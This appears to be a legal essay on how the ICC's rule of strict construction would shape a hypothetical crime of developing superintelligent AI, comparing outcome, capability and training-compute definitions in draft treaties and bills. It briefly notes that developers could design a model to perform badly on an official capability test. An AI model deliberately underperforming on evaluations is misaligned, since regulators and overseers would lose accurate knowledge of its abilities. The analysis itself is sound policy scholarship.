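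Van den Wyngaert's reading fits the text better. Eboe-Osuji's authorities concern when to resolve an ambiguity in the accused's favour, but the requirement to construe strictly is in a separate sentence and does not depend on ambiguity. His examples of strained construction are also weak support for widening a crime. One comes from a motor insurance dispute, and in another, *R v A*, the strained reading helped the defence by relaxing a limit on questioning the complainant in a rape trial.

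But he is right that nobody can tell whether a definition is ambiguous before interpreting it. Van den Wyngaert also began with the ordinary meaning of the words, as the Vienna Convention requires. The disagreement is over whether a judge who has looked at the words and their context may then use the law's purpose to broaden the definition of the crime.

The Court's appeals judges have not settled the matter. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, they decided that holding people responsible as co-perpetrators did not breach Article 22, which weakened Van den Wyngaert's position. But Judge Howard Morrison still rejected the indirect version of the theory, writing in an annex to the ICC (2021) appeal judgment on Bosco Ntaganda that it "has no basis in the Statute".

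### From Bemba to Kenya

The Court took strict construction most seriously in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed crimes in the Central African Republic. In 2009 the pre-trial judges decided, partly because of Article 22(2), that the Statute's default mental element of intent and knowledge does not cover people who merely foresee a risk and accept it. On this reading, executives who knew an AI model might cause harm and went ahead anyway would not be guilty of a crime defined by that harm unless the drafters expressly included recklessness.

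The same judges relied on strict construction when they asked whether a commander's failure to control troops must have contributed to the troops' crimes. The Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes committed "as a result of" such a failure, so the judges required a causal link, although the earlier tribunals had not. When the trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, Judge Kuniko Ozaki used Article 22(2) to support a similar requirement. Her two colleagues mentioned the article too, but Schabas considers their reference a formality. (The appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018 on other grounds.)

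The rule has also affected prosecutors. In October 2015 the Court's prosecutor cited the instruction in the Elements of Crimes when explaining why she would not open an investigation in Honduras.

Judges paid Article 22(2) much less attention in March 2010, when they authorised an investigation into the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. A crime against humanity requires an attack that furthers the policy of a state or an "organization", a term the Statute does not define. The majority admitted that the text was unclear, but preferred to decide case by case without a rigid definition. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented because he thought the organisation had to resemble a state, and according to the ICC (2010) he felt unable to authorise the investigation. He reached this narrow reading through the Vienna Convention alone, and the majority did not apply Article 22(2) either. The majority's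 omission is surprising, because an unclear definition is an obvious reason to consider lenity.

If states added AI development to the list of crimes against humanity and kept the policy requirement, the Kenyan dispute would arise again. An AI company has a board, a strategy and a great deal of money, but it does not govern territory or command an army. It might well count as an organisation under the majority's flexible approach, but its lawyers would have a strong argument under Kaul's reading that it did not.

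*Mapping interpretation by the International Criminal Court* suggests that such inconsistency is common. The study traced how the Court used eleven elements of the Vienna Convention's method, such as ordinary meaning and purpose, in ten interpretations. It found no consistent pattern and concluded that the practice may conflict with strict construction. Ten interpretations are a small sample, and different questions call for different elements, but a defendant would struggle to predict which ones the judges would use.

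### What is an "attack"?

In 2012 Islamist rebels took Timbuktu in northern Mali and ordered the destruction of mausoleums where local people worshipped. Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, who led the rebels' morality police, helped carry out the order. He pleaded guilty at the International Criminal Court to directing attacks against religious buildings and historic monuments, a war crime under Article 8(2)(e)(iv), and the Court convicted him in September 2016.

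Schabas argues that Al Mahdi acted unlawfully but did not commit this crime. In the law of war, an "attack" is an act of violence against an adversary, which usually means combat. The men who destroyed the mausoleums used pickaxes and iron bars in a city the rebels already controlled, and there seems to have been no fighting at the time.

The 1907 Hague Regulations treated the two situations separately. Article 27 protects religious buildings during sieges and bombardments, and Article 56 forbids an occupying force to destroy them. The drafters of the Rome Statute modelled their crime on Article 27. In Schabas's view, the judges broadened the crime because they wanted to protect cultural property and fight impunity. The guilty plea made that easier, since the defendant had no interest in contesting the definition.

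The issue arose again in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a commander in a Congolese militia. After capturing one town, his troops looted medical equipment from its hospital. In another, they broke down the doors of a church, dug trenches around it and lit a cooking fire inside. The trial judges decided that neither incident was an "attack", and the prosecutor appealed.

The appeals judges rejected the prosecutor's appeal by four votes to one in March 2021, but could not agree on a definition of "attack". *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2021) came close to Schabas's position. The two judges traced the crime to a United States proposal of 1997 that copied Article 27 almost word for word, and noted that negotiators had dropped an alternative based on Article 56. They concluded that "attack" means combat action. The prosecutor had warned that a narrow definition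 would leave some buildings unprotected. They answered that other crimes might cover the conduct, and that even if the word were ambiguous, Article 22(2) would require them to choose the meaning that favoured Ntaganda.

Morrison and Hofmański therefore used lenity as a last resort, much as Eboe-Osuji had recommended in 2016. Their result differed from his because they relied on specialist usage and the negotiating record, and did not widen the crime to close a gap.

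Eboe-Osuji, one of the other three judges, started from the ordinary dictionary meaning of "attack" and thought an attack need not happen during fighting. He still rejected the appeal, because he believed the prosecutor should have chosen a charge that fitted the conduct better. Judge Luz Ibáñez Carranza, the dissenter, thought the consequences of an act mattered most, and that looting or destruction could qualify as an attack if closely enough linked to the fighting.

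Bossa (2021), in *Separate opinion of Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa on the Prosecutor's appeal*, considered the trial judges' approach too narrow because the militia's house-to-house sweeps continued its assault. But she also voted against the prosecutor, because it was unclear when the soldiers had damaged the church and the looting of the hospital belonged under another charge. She nevertheless warned her colleagues not to create an "impunity gap".

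Ori Pomson's *Ntaganda Appeals Chamber Judgment Divided on Meaning of "Attack"* (Articles of War, 2021) attributes the split to method. Some judges began with general dictionaries and others with the law of war, and Pomson prefers the second approach. He also reads Bossa as agreeing with Morrison and Hofmański that an attack can take place only during hostilities. If he is right, three of the five judges held a view that is hard to reconcile with Al Mahdi's conviction. The judgment did not overturn that conviction or produce a definition that later judges must follow.

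### Two lawful models, merged

The dispute about "attack" concerned a word with a long history in the law of war, which "training" lacks. Suppose states amend the Statute to make it a crime to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer takes a model that required 5 × 10²³ FLOP, makes two copies, and trains each copy on different material with another 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Each new model took a total of 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is under the limit, so it is lawful.

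The developer then merges the two models by averaging their corresponding parameters. If each model has 70 billion parameters, this takes roughly 140 billion operations, less than a trillionth of the limit. Yet the merged model draws on (5 + 3 + 3) × 10²³, or 11 × 10²³, FLOP of training, which is above the limit. Averaging does not always produce a better model, but suppose that it does here, that the result is exactly what the ban was meant to prevent, and that the developer planned all this to avoid the ban.

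Whether the developer has committed the crime depends on what "training" and "with" mean. Averaging counts as training if the word covers any process that sets a model's parameters, but not if it covers only running examples through a model and correcting its errors. "With" could refer to the computing used in one operation or to all the computing that contributed to the final model.

Under Van den Wyngaert's approach, the Court would acquit the developer, because each training run stayed below the limit and specialists would not normally call averaging two finished models a training run. The ban may have a gap, but on this view only states can fill it. The developer's intention to evade the ban makes no difference, because deliberately staying within the words of a criminal law is not a crime.

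Morrison and Hofmański's method would probably produce the same result in more steps. They would look for a specialist meaning and then study the negotiations. If states had considered a clause on merged models and dropped it, that would help the developer, just as the abandoned proposal based on Article 56 helped Ntaganda. If the record showed that states understood "training" to include merging, the developer could lose. If the record contained nothing on the point, they would apply lenity and decide for the defence.

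A judge who followed Eboe-Osuji could well convict. The ban is meant to prevent models with more than a certain amount of training, and it would be absurd if a developer could defeat it by splitting the work in two. "Training a model" can mean "carrying out all the training that went into a model", so the judge would have no doubt left for lenity to resolve.

The defence could answer with *Cutter v Eagle Star* (1998), a case that Eboe-Osuji himself discussed. The House of Lords accepted that a strained construction is sometimes proper but refused to treat a car park as a "road". The defence would argue that merging models is likewise not "training". A court that reasoned as Schabas believes the *Al Mahdi* judges did would be unlikely to accept this, because it would give more weight to the purpose of preventing dangerous models than to the usual meaning of the word.

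Article 22(2)'s ban on analogy would bar a prosecutor from arguing that merging deserves the same punishment as training because it is equally dangerous. A competent prosecutor would instead argue that the two runs and the merger were all stages of one act of training. That argument seeks the same conviction on the same facts, but it is about what the definition means, so the ban on analogy would not decide the case by itself.

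The defence would be stronger if the developer had trained each copy with only 2 × 10²³ additional FLOP. The merged model would then draw on 9 × 10²³, which is below the limit, and the prosecutor could reach 14 × 10²³ only by counting the shared starting model twice. The definition does not settle how to count, and the purpose of the ban gives little reason to count the same computing twice, so judges of every school should acquit.

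An acquittal in the original case would be a setback for the states that wrote the ban. They could amend it to cover any process that sets or combines a model's parameters, and to count all the computing used to produce the final model. But the amendment would apply only to later conduct, and until it took effect other developers could copy the method. The new wording might also miss other ways of gaining capability without a large training run, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, or using more computing for each answer.

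The developer could not count on an acquittal either. The Court's trial judges have read "attack" broadly in one case and narrowly in another, and the appeal judges did not resolve the disagreement. National courts, which would have the first chance to try the case, follow their own rules of interpretation. A careful lawyer would probably advise the developer not to merge the models, even though a strict reading of the crime allows it.

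## Defining the forbidden conduct by outcome, capability or training compute

The developer who merged two models had a good defence because the hypothetical crime depended on how much computing went into training. Drafters could instead forbid systems able to cause a particular outcome, such as human extinction, or systems with particular capabilities, such as breaking into computers unaided. The existing drafts, none of which is law, use all three approaches and often combine them.

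Whether drafters define the crime by outcome, capability or training compute, the definition has to be clear and match the conduct that is dangerous. A clear ban would not make anyone safer if its test were unrelated to the danger.

### Outcome: a system that could destroy humanity

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website defines ASI as any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition almost exactly matches the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. Unlike a FLOP limit, it would not cover a harmless medical system or go out of date.

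The difficulty is proving that a system meets the definition. In September 2025 a lawyer writing on the forum LessWrong objected that such a rule cannot be applied until the harm has occurred. The only conclusive evidence that an AI can destroy humanity would be that it had done so, and no court would then be left to hear the case. Any earlier evidence would support only a forecast, which a defence lawyer could find experts to dispute.

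The objection does not show that prosecutors could never act in time, because criminal law often punishes attempts. Article 25(3)(f) of the Rome Statute requires only a substantial step towards the crime, and the draft treaty likewise forbids states to "seek to develop" ASI. But a prosecutor who charged an attempt would have to prove what the developers intended. A company may well intend to build an AI that outperforms every human scientist, but experts disagree about whether that AI could also kill everyone. An executive who sincerely believes it could not would lack the intent to build a forbidden AI.

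The easiest people to convict would therefore be those who agree with the treaty writers about the danger and develop the AI anyway. An executive who had never looked into the danger would have a better defence than one who had commissioned a study of it, so companies would have an incentive not to investigate.

Whether an AI could succeed also depends on its surroundings. The same model may be harmless on a disconnected computer and dangerous with internet access, money and an automated laboratory. If biotechnology firms made it much easier to order dangerous viruses, a model that a company had finished years earlier and left unchanged might meet the definition for the first time. A crime limited to developing such a system would not cover the company, but one that included possession might.

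The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI's published draft of the British bill, sets a lower threshold. It defines an ASI system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, subvert, circumvent or otherwise defeat the "relevant human authorities". These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and police forces. A prosecutor would not have to prove anything about extinction, and officials could test part of the definition directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a copy of a government network.

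The list of authorities is ambiguous, however. The draft joins the four bodies with "and", so a defendant could argue that a system must be able to defeat all of them. If defeating one is enough, a program that helps large-scale fraudsters evade the police might count as superintelligence. A court bound by Article 22(2) would have to adopt the defendant's narrower reading, which is probably closer to what the drafters meant.

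The American bill also has an outcome test. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar described systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Cappelletti reported that the version they introduced later that month also covers destruction. Disempowerment is a reasonable concern, since people could lose control of their future without dying, but it is much harder to recognise than extinction. A prosecutor would need a way to distinguish it from a society gradually leaving more of its decisions to software.

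Drafters can define an outcome more precisely by using numbers. California's law on frontier AI developers, which CounselStack reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures specify how much harm counts, but "material" leaves open how likely the harm must be. The definition serves mainly to determine what developers must assess and report. Drafters of a crime would need firmer wording on probability, and could perhaps borrow the "substantial likelihood" of severe damage from the proposed crime of ecocide.

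### Capability: human performance and test scores

Capability definitions look more practical because developers already test their models. According to the sponsors' summary of 3 September, the main capability definition in the American bill covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the version introduced on 23 September as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

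If that paraphrase is exact, the sponsors narrowed the definition considerably in three weeks. A system that equals people at only two-fifths of cognitive tasks arguably meets the September summary but not the later wording. Neither version specifies which humans a system should be compared with. The choice matters because nearly any current chatbot outperforms the average adult on legal questions, but a specialist might still catch its mistakes.

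Uneven ability makes the comparison harder still. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A court could decide that these agents match human researchers at one kind of work and not at another. To decide whether they do so across "most" tasks, it would have to divide research into tasks and count them, and the answer would depend on how it divided them. If monitoring counted as five tasks and writing code as one, the agents would seem to match human researchers on a far larger share of tasks than if the numbers were reversed.

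A statute could avoid this by naming a test and a threshold score, but guilt could then depend on how the test was run. Suppose the statute prohibited any model that scores 80% or more on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test with unfamiliar game-like environments. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. OpenAI would have committed a crime only if the law counted the score from the adapted setup.

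The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the American summary seems to deal with this, since the higher score counts if changing the test setup is easy. But a developer cannot know about every easy modification in advance. Users often find better ways of working with a model months after its release, and the model would then turn out to have met the definition from the start. Article 30 of the Rome Statute would normally protect the developer from a charge of knowingly building it. It would give less protection to a company that kept running the model after the discovery, particularly under a law like ControlAI's draft, which treats each day of a continuing activity as a new offence.

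It would be better to appoint an official tester and fix the test setup in advance. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill sponsored by U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, would have the energy secretary establish an evaluation programme for advanced AI. A criminal law could treat the published result of such a programme as decisive. Developers would then know which score mattered, but they could also design a model to do badly on the official test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect.

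### Precursors

Both national drafts also cover abilities that fall short of superintelligence but might lead to it. The American bill calls them "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

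In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by its sponsors' own account, the bill's ban on precursors outlaws today's leading systems. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The first listed characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the sponsors said when they introduced the bill that existing models could already automate research to build smarter AI.

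Schlangen is probably right about the sponsors' view, but a press release would not bind a defendant. "Automate the process" of AI research could mean automating any part of it (the broad reading) or all of it (the narrow reading). OpenAI's agents would satisfy the broad reading because they automate some monitoring of training runs. The narrow reading would exclude a system that fails three-quarters of the tasks in another part of the work. A court that construed the words strictly would choose the narrow reading, and the bill would then cover much less than its sponsors or critics suppose.

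On the broad reading, the bill is reasonably clear for the leading laboratories, which would know that their models were illegal, but it could be criticized as too broad. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If its wording on deception is as broad as Roll Call's summary, however, it might cover a poker program that bluffs. A law that covers many ordinary systems leaves officials to choose whom to prosecute, and the principle of legality is partly meant to prevent such discretion.

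ControlAI's British draft divides precursors into three groups. Resources are measurable inputs such as computing capacity, which suppliers would have to monitor and report. Skills are abilities whose improvement suggests a system is nearing ASI. Ministers would have to list at least four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Accelerants are research goals that would make ASI much more likely, beginning with automated AI research.

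The draft defines most of these at length. A system has a skill "independently" only if human involvement is too slight to count as meaningful direction. Automated research counts when an AI influences the goals, designs or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could follow that rule by having an employee approve each stage, but it would evade the rule's purpose if the employee approved everything without reading it.

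The offences are much broader than the definitions. Section 7 makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop ASI or to "facilitate" its development, and facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. If a security company trains a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, the training improves the model's ability to attack computer systems, so it may count as facilitating ASI development even if the model can do nothing else. The intended benefits are no defence, and the maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment.

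Whether an improvement is "material" depends on what a person with relevant expertise would think of the available evidence. Ministers could publish thresholds, but these would not be conclusive evidence. This makes it harder for developers to evade the law by staying just below a threshold, but it also means that a company that stayed below every published threshold could still face a trial in which experts disagreed about its model.

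ControlAI's draft deals better with developers who discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it. It would require ministers to set up a scheme for reporting accidental results, so that people who had taken the prescribed precautions would not be discouraged from coming forward by fear of being charged. An international crime defined by capability would need a similar scheme, because otherwise these developers would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

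ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* also contains a small cross-referencing error that shows how exact criminal drafting has to be. Section 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore the prescribed precautions, but the section that sets the fine refers to an offence under section 13(7), which is about ministers reviewing their own assessment. Read literally, the bill sets no penalty for ignoring the precautions. It credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with supporting the drafting, so the error was not due to inexperience. Parliament could correct it quickly, but states would need a further amendment to correct a similar error in the Rome Statute.

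### Training compute: the arithmetic of a limit

A limit in FLOP avoids arguments about what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese language model released in December 2024, is a convenient example because its developer published the necessary figures. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, since it sends different tokens through different parts of the network. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

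6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times the correct figure. A law that required developers to estimate compute with this formula would have to specify that only the parameters active for each token count.

Whether training DeepSeek-V3 would have been a crime depends on which proposed limit a court applied. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which define the ban with a numerical limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the lowest limit. It uses the same training limits as the If Anyone Builds It draft. The other three, all from 2025, are a proposal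 for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Banned, at over three times the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None stated | Allowed, at a third of the limit |
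| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Below both limits |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Below both limits |

The training compute limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a developer could use about 300 times as much compute as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. According to Stan, the American bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, so that part of the bill would not affect a model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 either.

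Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. They acknowledge that some models already slightly exceeded it in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Caution is a good reason for states to set a low limit in a treaty, but a weaker reason to send a developer to prison, because the developer might only have made another model of a kind that anyone can download.

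The limit is at least fairly certain for the developer, but a prosecutor working from outside has a harder task. DeepSeek reported that pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same top speed as the H100 in the usual 16-bit format. At that speed, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times what they did. DeepSeek also did much of the work in an 8-bit format, in which the chips can run twice as fast, which raises the maximum to about 1.9 × 10²⁵. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and hours could not have ruled out a breach of a 10²⁵ limit. To prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt, the prosecution would need the developer's records.

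Number formats affect the definition as well as the evidence. A chip can do more operations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits, so a legislator has to decide whether a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the count is the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, "whichever is higher". The draft does not define "equivalent", but its formula for measuring chips suggests that a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation as half of one.

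On that reading, 8 × 10²³ operations in a 32-bit format count as 1.6 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. The same number in an 8-bit format converts to 4 × 10²³ but still counts as 8 × 10²³, because the higher figure applies. Developers therefore cannot halve their total by using lower-precision arithmetic. The rule is slightly harsh on developers who need greater precision, but a competent engineer could apply it easily once the drafters had specified the conversion.

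The same draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, because a fairly small amount of further training can make an existing model much more capable. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only about 5,000 chip hours, or roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at the rate achieved in pre-training. The draft also treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so a company that trained DeepSeek-V3 on another trillion tokens would use about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and break the rule, even though it could lawfully use four times as much to train a new model.

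This second limit would have covered the developer in the earlier hypothetical, who trained two copies of a model with another 3 × 10²³ FLOP each before merging them. It would not necessarily cover a developer who carried out five post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, because it applies to "any post-training run" and the draft does not provide for adding runs together. California's law is clearer on this point, since its compute threshold counts the original training together with later fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes.

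### Why the number ages

Even if compute is counted perfectly, a fixed FLOP limit will allow more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halved every year, after three years a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. Scher and colleagues expect models at their limit to become more capable, potentially much more, before any agreement takes effect. They therefore also want to restrict some AI research, which would extend the ban beyond people who operate large numbers of chips to people who publish ideas.

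Koopmanschap and Barten think a limit on training compute would have to keep falling to cover the same dangers. Lowering it repeatedly would make the law less certain and harder to enforce. They estimate that satellites can usually find a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is hiding it, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a year.

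A falling limit would also weaken the specialist argument from *Cantoni*, because people outside the large companies could exceed it. At 10²² FLOP, a single H100 could reach the limit in four months at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a year at a more realistic one. The law would then apply to university departments and hobbyists, who are much less likely than those companies to know that the limit had changed.

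Distillation is a more immediate problem, because it passes on much of one model's ability without repeating its training. If a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens written by a much stronger one, the training takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of the 10²⁴ limit. The smaller model may still acquire some of the abilities that made the stronger one dangerous.

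Drafters could also count the compute used to train the stronger model. But much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, and a developer who collected it would not know how much compute was used to train them. The rule would need to distinguish deliberate copying from ordinary data collection, perhaps based on whether the developer obtained the outputs in order to copy the stronger model.

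As passed in 2025, New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from those if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 dropped the coverage of distilled models, so a developer who distils a frontier model now falls within the law only by meeting its general definition some other way. If legislators dropped distillation from a law that imposes duties on companies and does not send developers to prison, drafters of a crime may be tempted to do the same, which would leave open one of the easiest ways around a compute limit.

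A training limit also doesn't count the compute used to run a model. Many systems can solve harder problems if they work for longer or make repeated attempts. DeepSeek-V3 needs very roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would therefore take about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Those attempts might solve a problem that the model would otherwise fail to solve, yet they would use less than 1/400,000 of the compute used in training.

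The If Anyone Builds It draft does not count this computing towards its limits, which apply only to processes that change a model's parameters. Counting it would make operators criminals simply for having many users, since a service that produced a trillion tokens a day with a model of this kind would use 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* offer a better approach by also capping processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively. The lower cap corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. A speed cap can cover chips that run models as well as those that train them, but it does not restrict an efficient system on a smaller cluster.

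### Combining the tests

Each approach fails in a different way, so drafters want to combine them. The effect depends on whether they join the parts with "or" or with "and". The American bill mostly uses "or". It prohibits a system that meets either definition of ASI or shows any precursor trait. This leaves fewer gaps, but the crime then covers everything that any part covers and is as uncertain as the vaguest part.

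Joining the parts with "and" narrows the crime. Suppose it required a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, no authorisation from the responsible agency, and knowledge that the model was likely to have one of several listed abilities. The medical researcher would not be liable because the model lacked those abilities, and neither would the student, because the training run was too small. But a developer could avoid liability by distilling a dangerous model with very little compute, and prosecutors would still need to prove what the developer knew about the model's abilities.

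The If Anyone Builds It draft combines outcome and compute in a more unusual way. Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This removes the need to prove intent, since an inspector only has to measure the compute and check for a permit. The assumption is fairly harmless between states, because a government that finds an unauthorised training run in another country wants to stop it and should not have to wait for an inquiry into motives.

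In a criminal trial, the same assumption would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Article 66 of the Rome Statute requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Article 67(1)(i) protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". If the crime consisted of aiming at ASI, the prosecution would have to prove that aim. States could not include the assumption in an ordinary crime added to the Statute without also changing those guarantees.

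National courts might be more flexible. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a smuggling conviction based on a presumption in French customs law that a person in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them. Amosi Salabiaku had collected a trunk containing cannabis at a Paris airport. The Court held that states may use such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. Salabiaku could have escaped liability by showing that he could not have known what was in the trunk.

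The draft treaty's assumption would have difficulty meeting even that standard, because it allows no rebuttal and far more would be at stake than in a customs case. It also lacks a good factual basis. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a rule that required anyone found with an illegal drug to disprove an intention to sell it. The Court thought it irrational to infer trafficking from possession of a very small amount. Inferring an aim to build superintelligence from 10²⁴ FLOP looks similarly weak, because DeepSeek and OpenAI have both exceeded that figure with models that are plainly not superintelligent. The inference would be stronger at 10²⁷.

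ControlAI's draft contains milder versions of the same idea. It presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing ASI whenever someone's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. An individual has a defence, but must show that they had no intention of taking part, had no reasonable way of knowing, and took all reasonable steps. If an engineer proved the first two but had missed one reasonable step, the defence would fail. British courts have sometimes read such clauses as requiring the accused only to raise the issue, after which the prosecution must disprove it. The International Criminal Court could not impose even that requirement if it amounted to an "onus of rebuttal".

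States could get most of what the presumption offers more simply by making it a crime to knowingly train a model above a published compute limit without authorisation, with no mention of superintelligence. The prosecution would then have to prove that the training exceeded the limit, that it was unauthorised, and that the defendant knew both facts. The offence would accurately describe the defendant's conduct as breaking a safety rule, and it would warrant a much lower maximum sentence. A separate and graver crime could cover people who actually aimed to build superintelligence.

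Prosecutors of the graver crime would often have good evidence of the aim without the presumption. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly state their goal of building systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, and a company's plans and internal messages would usually reveal more. The presumption would matter most against defendants who left no such evidence, some of them because they never had the aim.

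## The weapons annex that has stayed empty

Any compute limit or list of forbidden abilities will go out of date, so drafters may want to put it in an annex rather than in the article that defines the crime. The Rome Statute has a war crime with this structure. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) forbids the use of cruel or indiscriminate weapons, but only if an annex lists them. States agreed on the article in July 1998 and have never listed a weapon, so the prosecutor cannot charge anyone under it.

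### Three conditions

The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the Review Conference* (2009) includes a 2009 proposal by Mexico that quotes most of the clause. The weapon must be "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" or "inherently indiscriminate". Suffering is unnecessary when it goes beyond what it takes to put a soldier out of action. A shell with plastic fragments that X-rays cannot detect stops a soldier no better than a metal one, but the wound is much harder to treat. A weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot aim it at a military target or cannot contain its effects, as with a contagious disease.

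The weapon must also be "the subject of a comprehensive prohibition", a phrase the Statute does not define. A ban might be comprehensive because it forbids making, storing and using the weapon, or because nearly every state has accepted it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, fits the first description but not the second, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Mexico assumed that only a treaty could supply the prohibition, so it proposed a separate crime of using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, which would not depend on the annex.

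Finally, states must add the weapon to the annex "by an amendment" to the Statute. Under Article 121, a proposed amendment must circulate for at least three months before the Assembly of States Parties can take it up. If there is no consensus, two-thirds of the member states must vote for it. Governments must then ratify it, and it takes effect no sooner than a year after that. Even if every state agreed at once, the process would take about fifteen months.

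Chemical weapons easily satisfy the first two conditions. Almost every state has joined the 1993 convention that bans them. But because the annex is empty, using them is not a crime under this clause.

### The bargain of July 1998

The negotiators in Rome knew that weapons would change. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 27th Meeting* (1998), the Dominican Republic favoured a potentially open list of weapons that could take account of technological progress in the arms industry, while Israel wanted the Statute to name each prohibited weapon because clear definitions were a matter of legal principle. Drafters of an international AI crime would have the same disagreement.

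In 1998, however, the main obstacle was nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had advised that using them would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether this was so in extreme cases of self-defence. In Rome, India cited the opinion as confirmation that using nuclear weapons was unlawful, and Britain replied that one delegation had grossly distorted it. A general ban on indiscriminate weapons would have left judges at the new court to settle the argument, a risk nuclear-armed states did not want to take.

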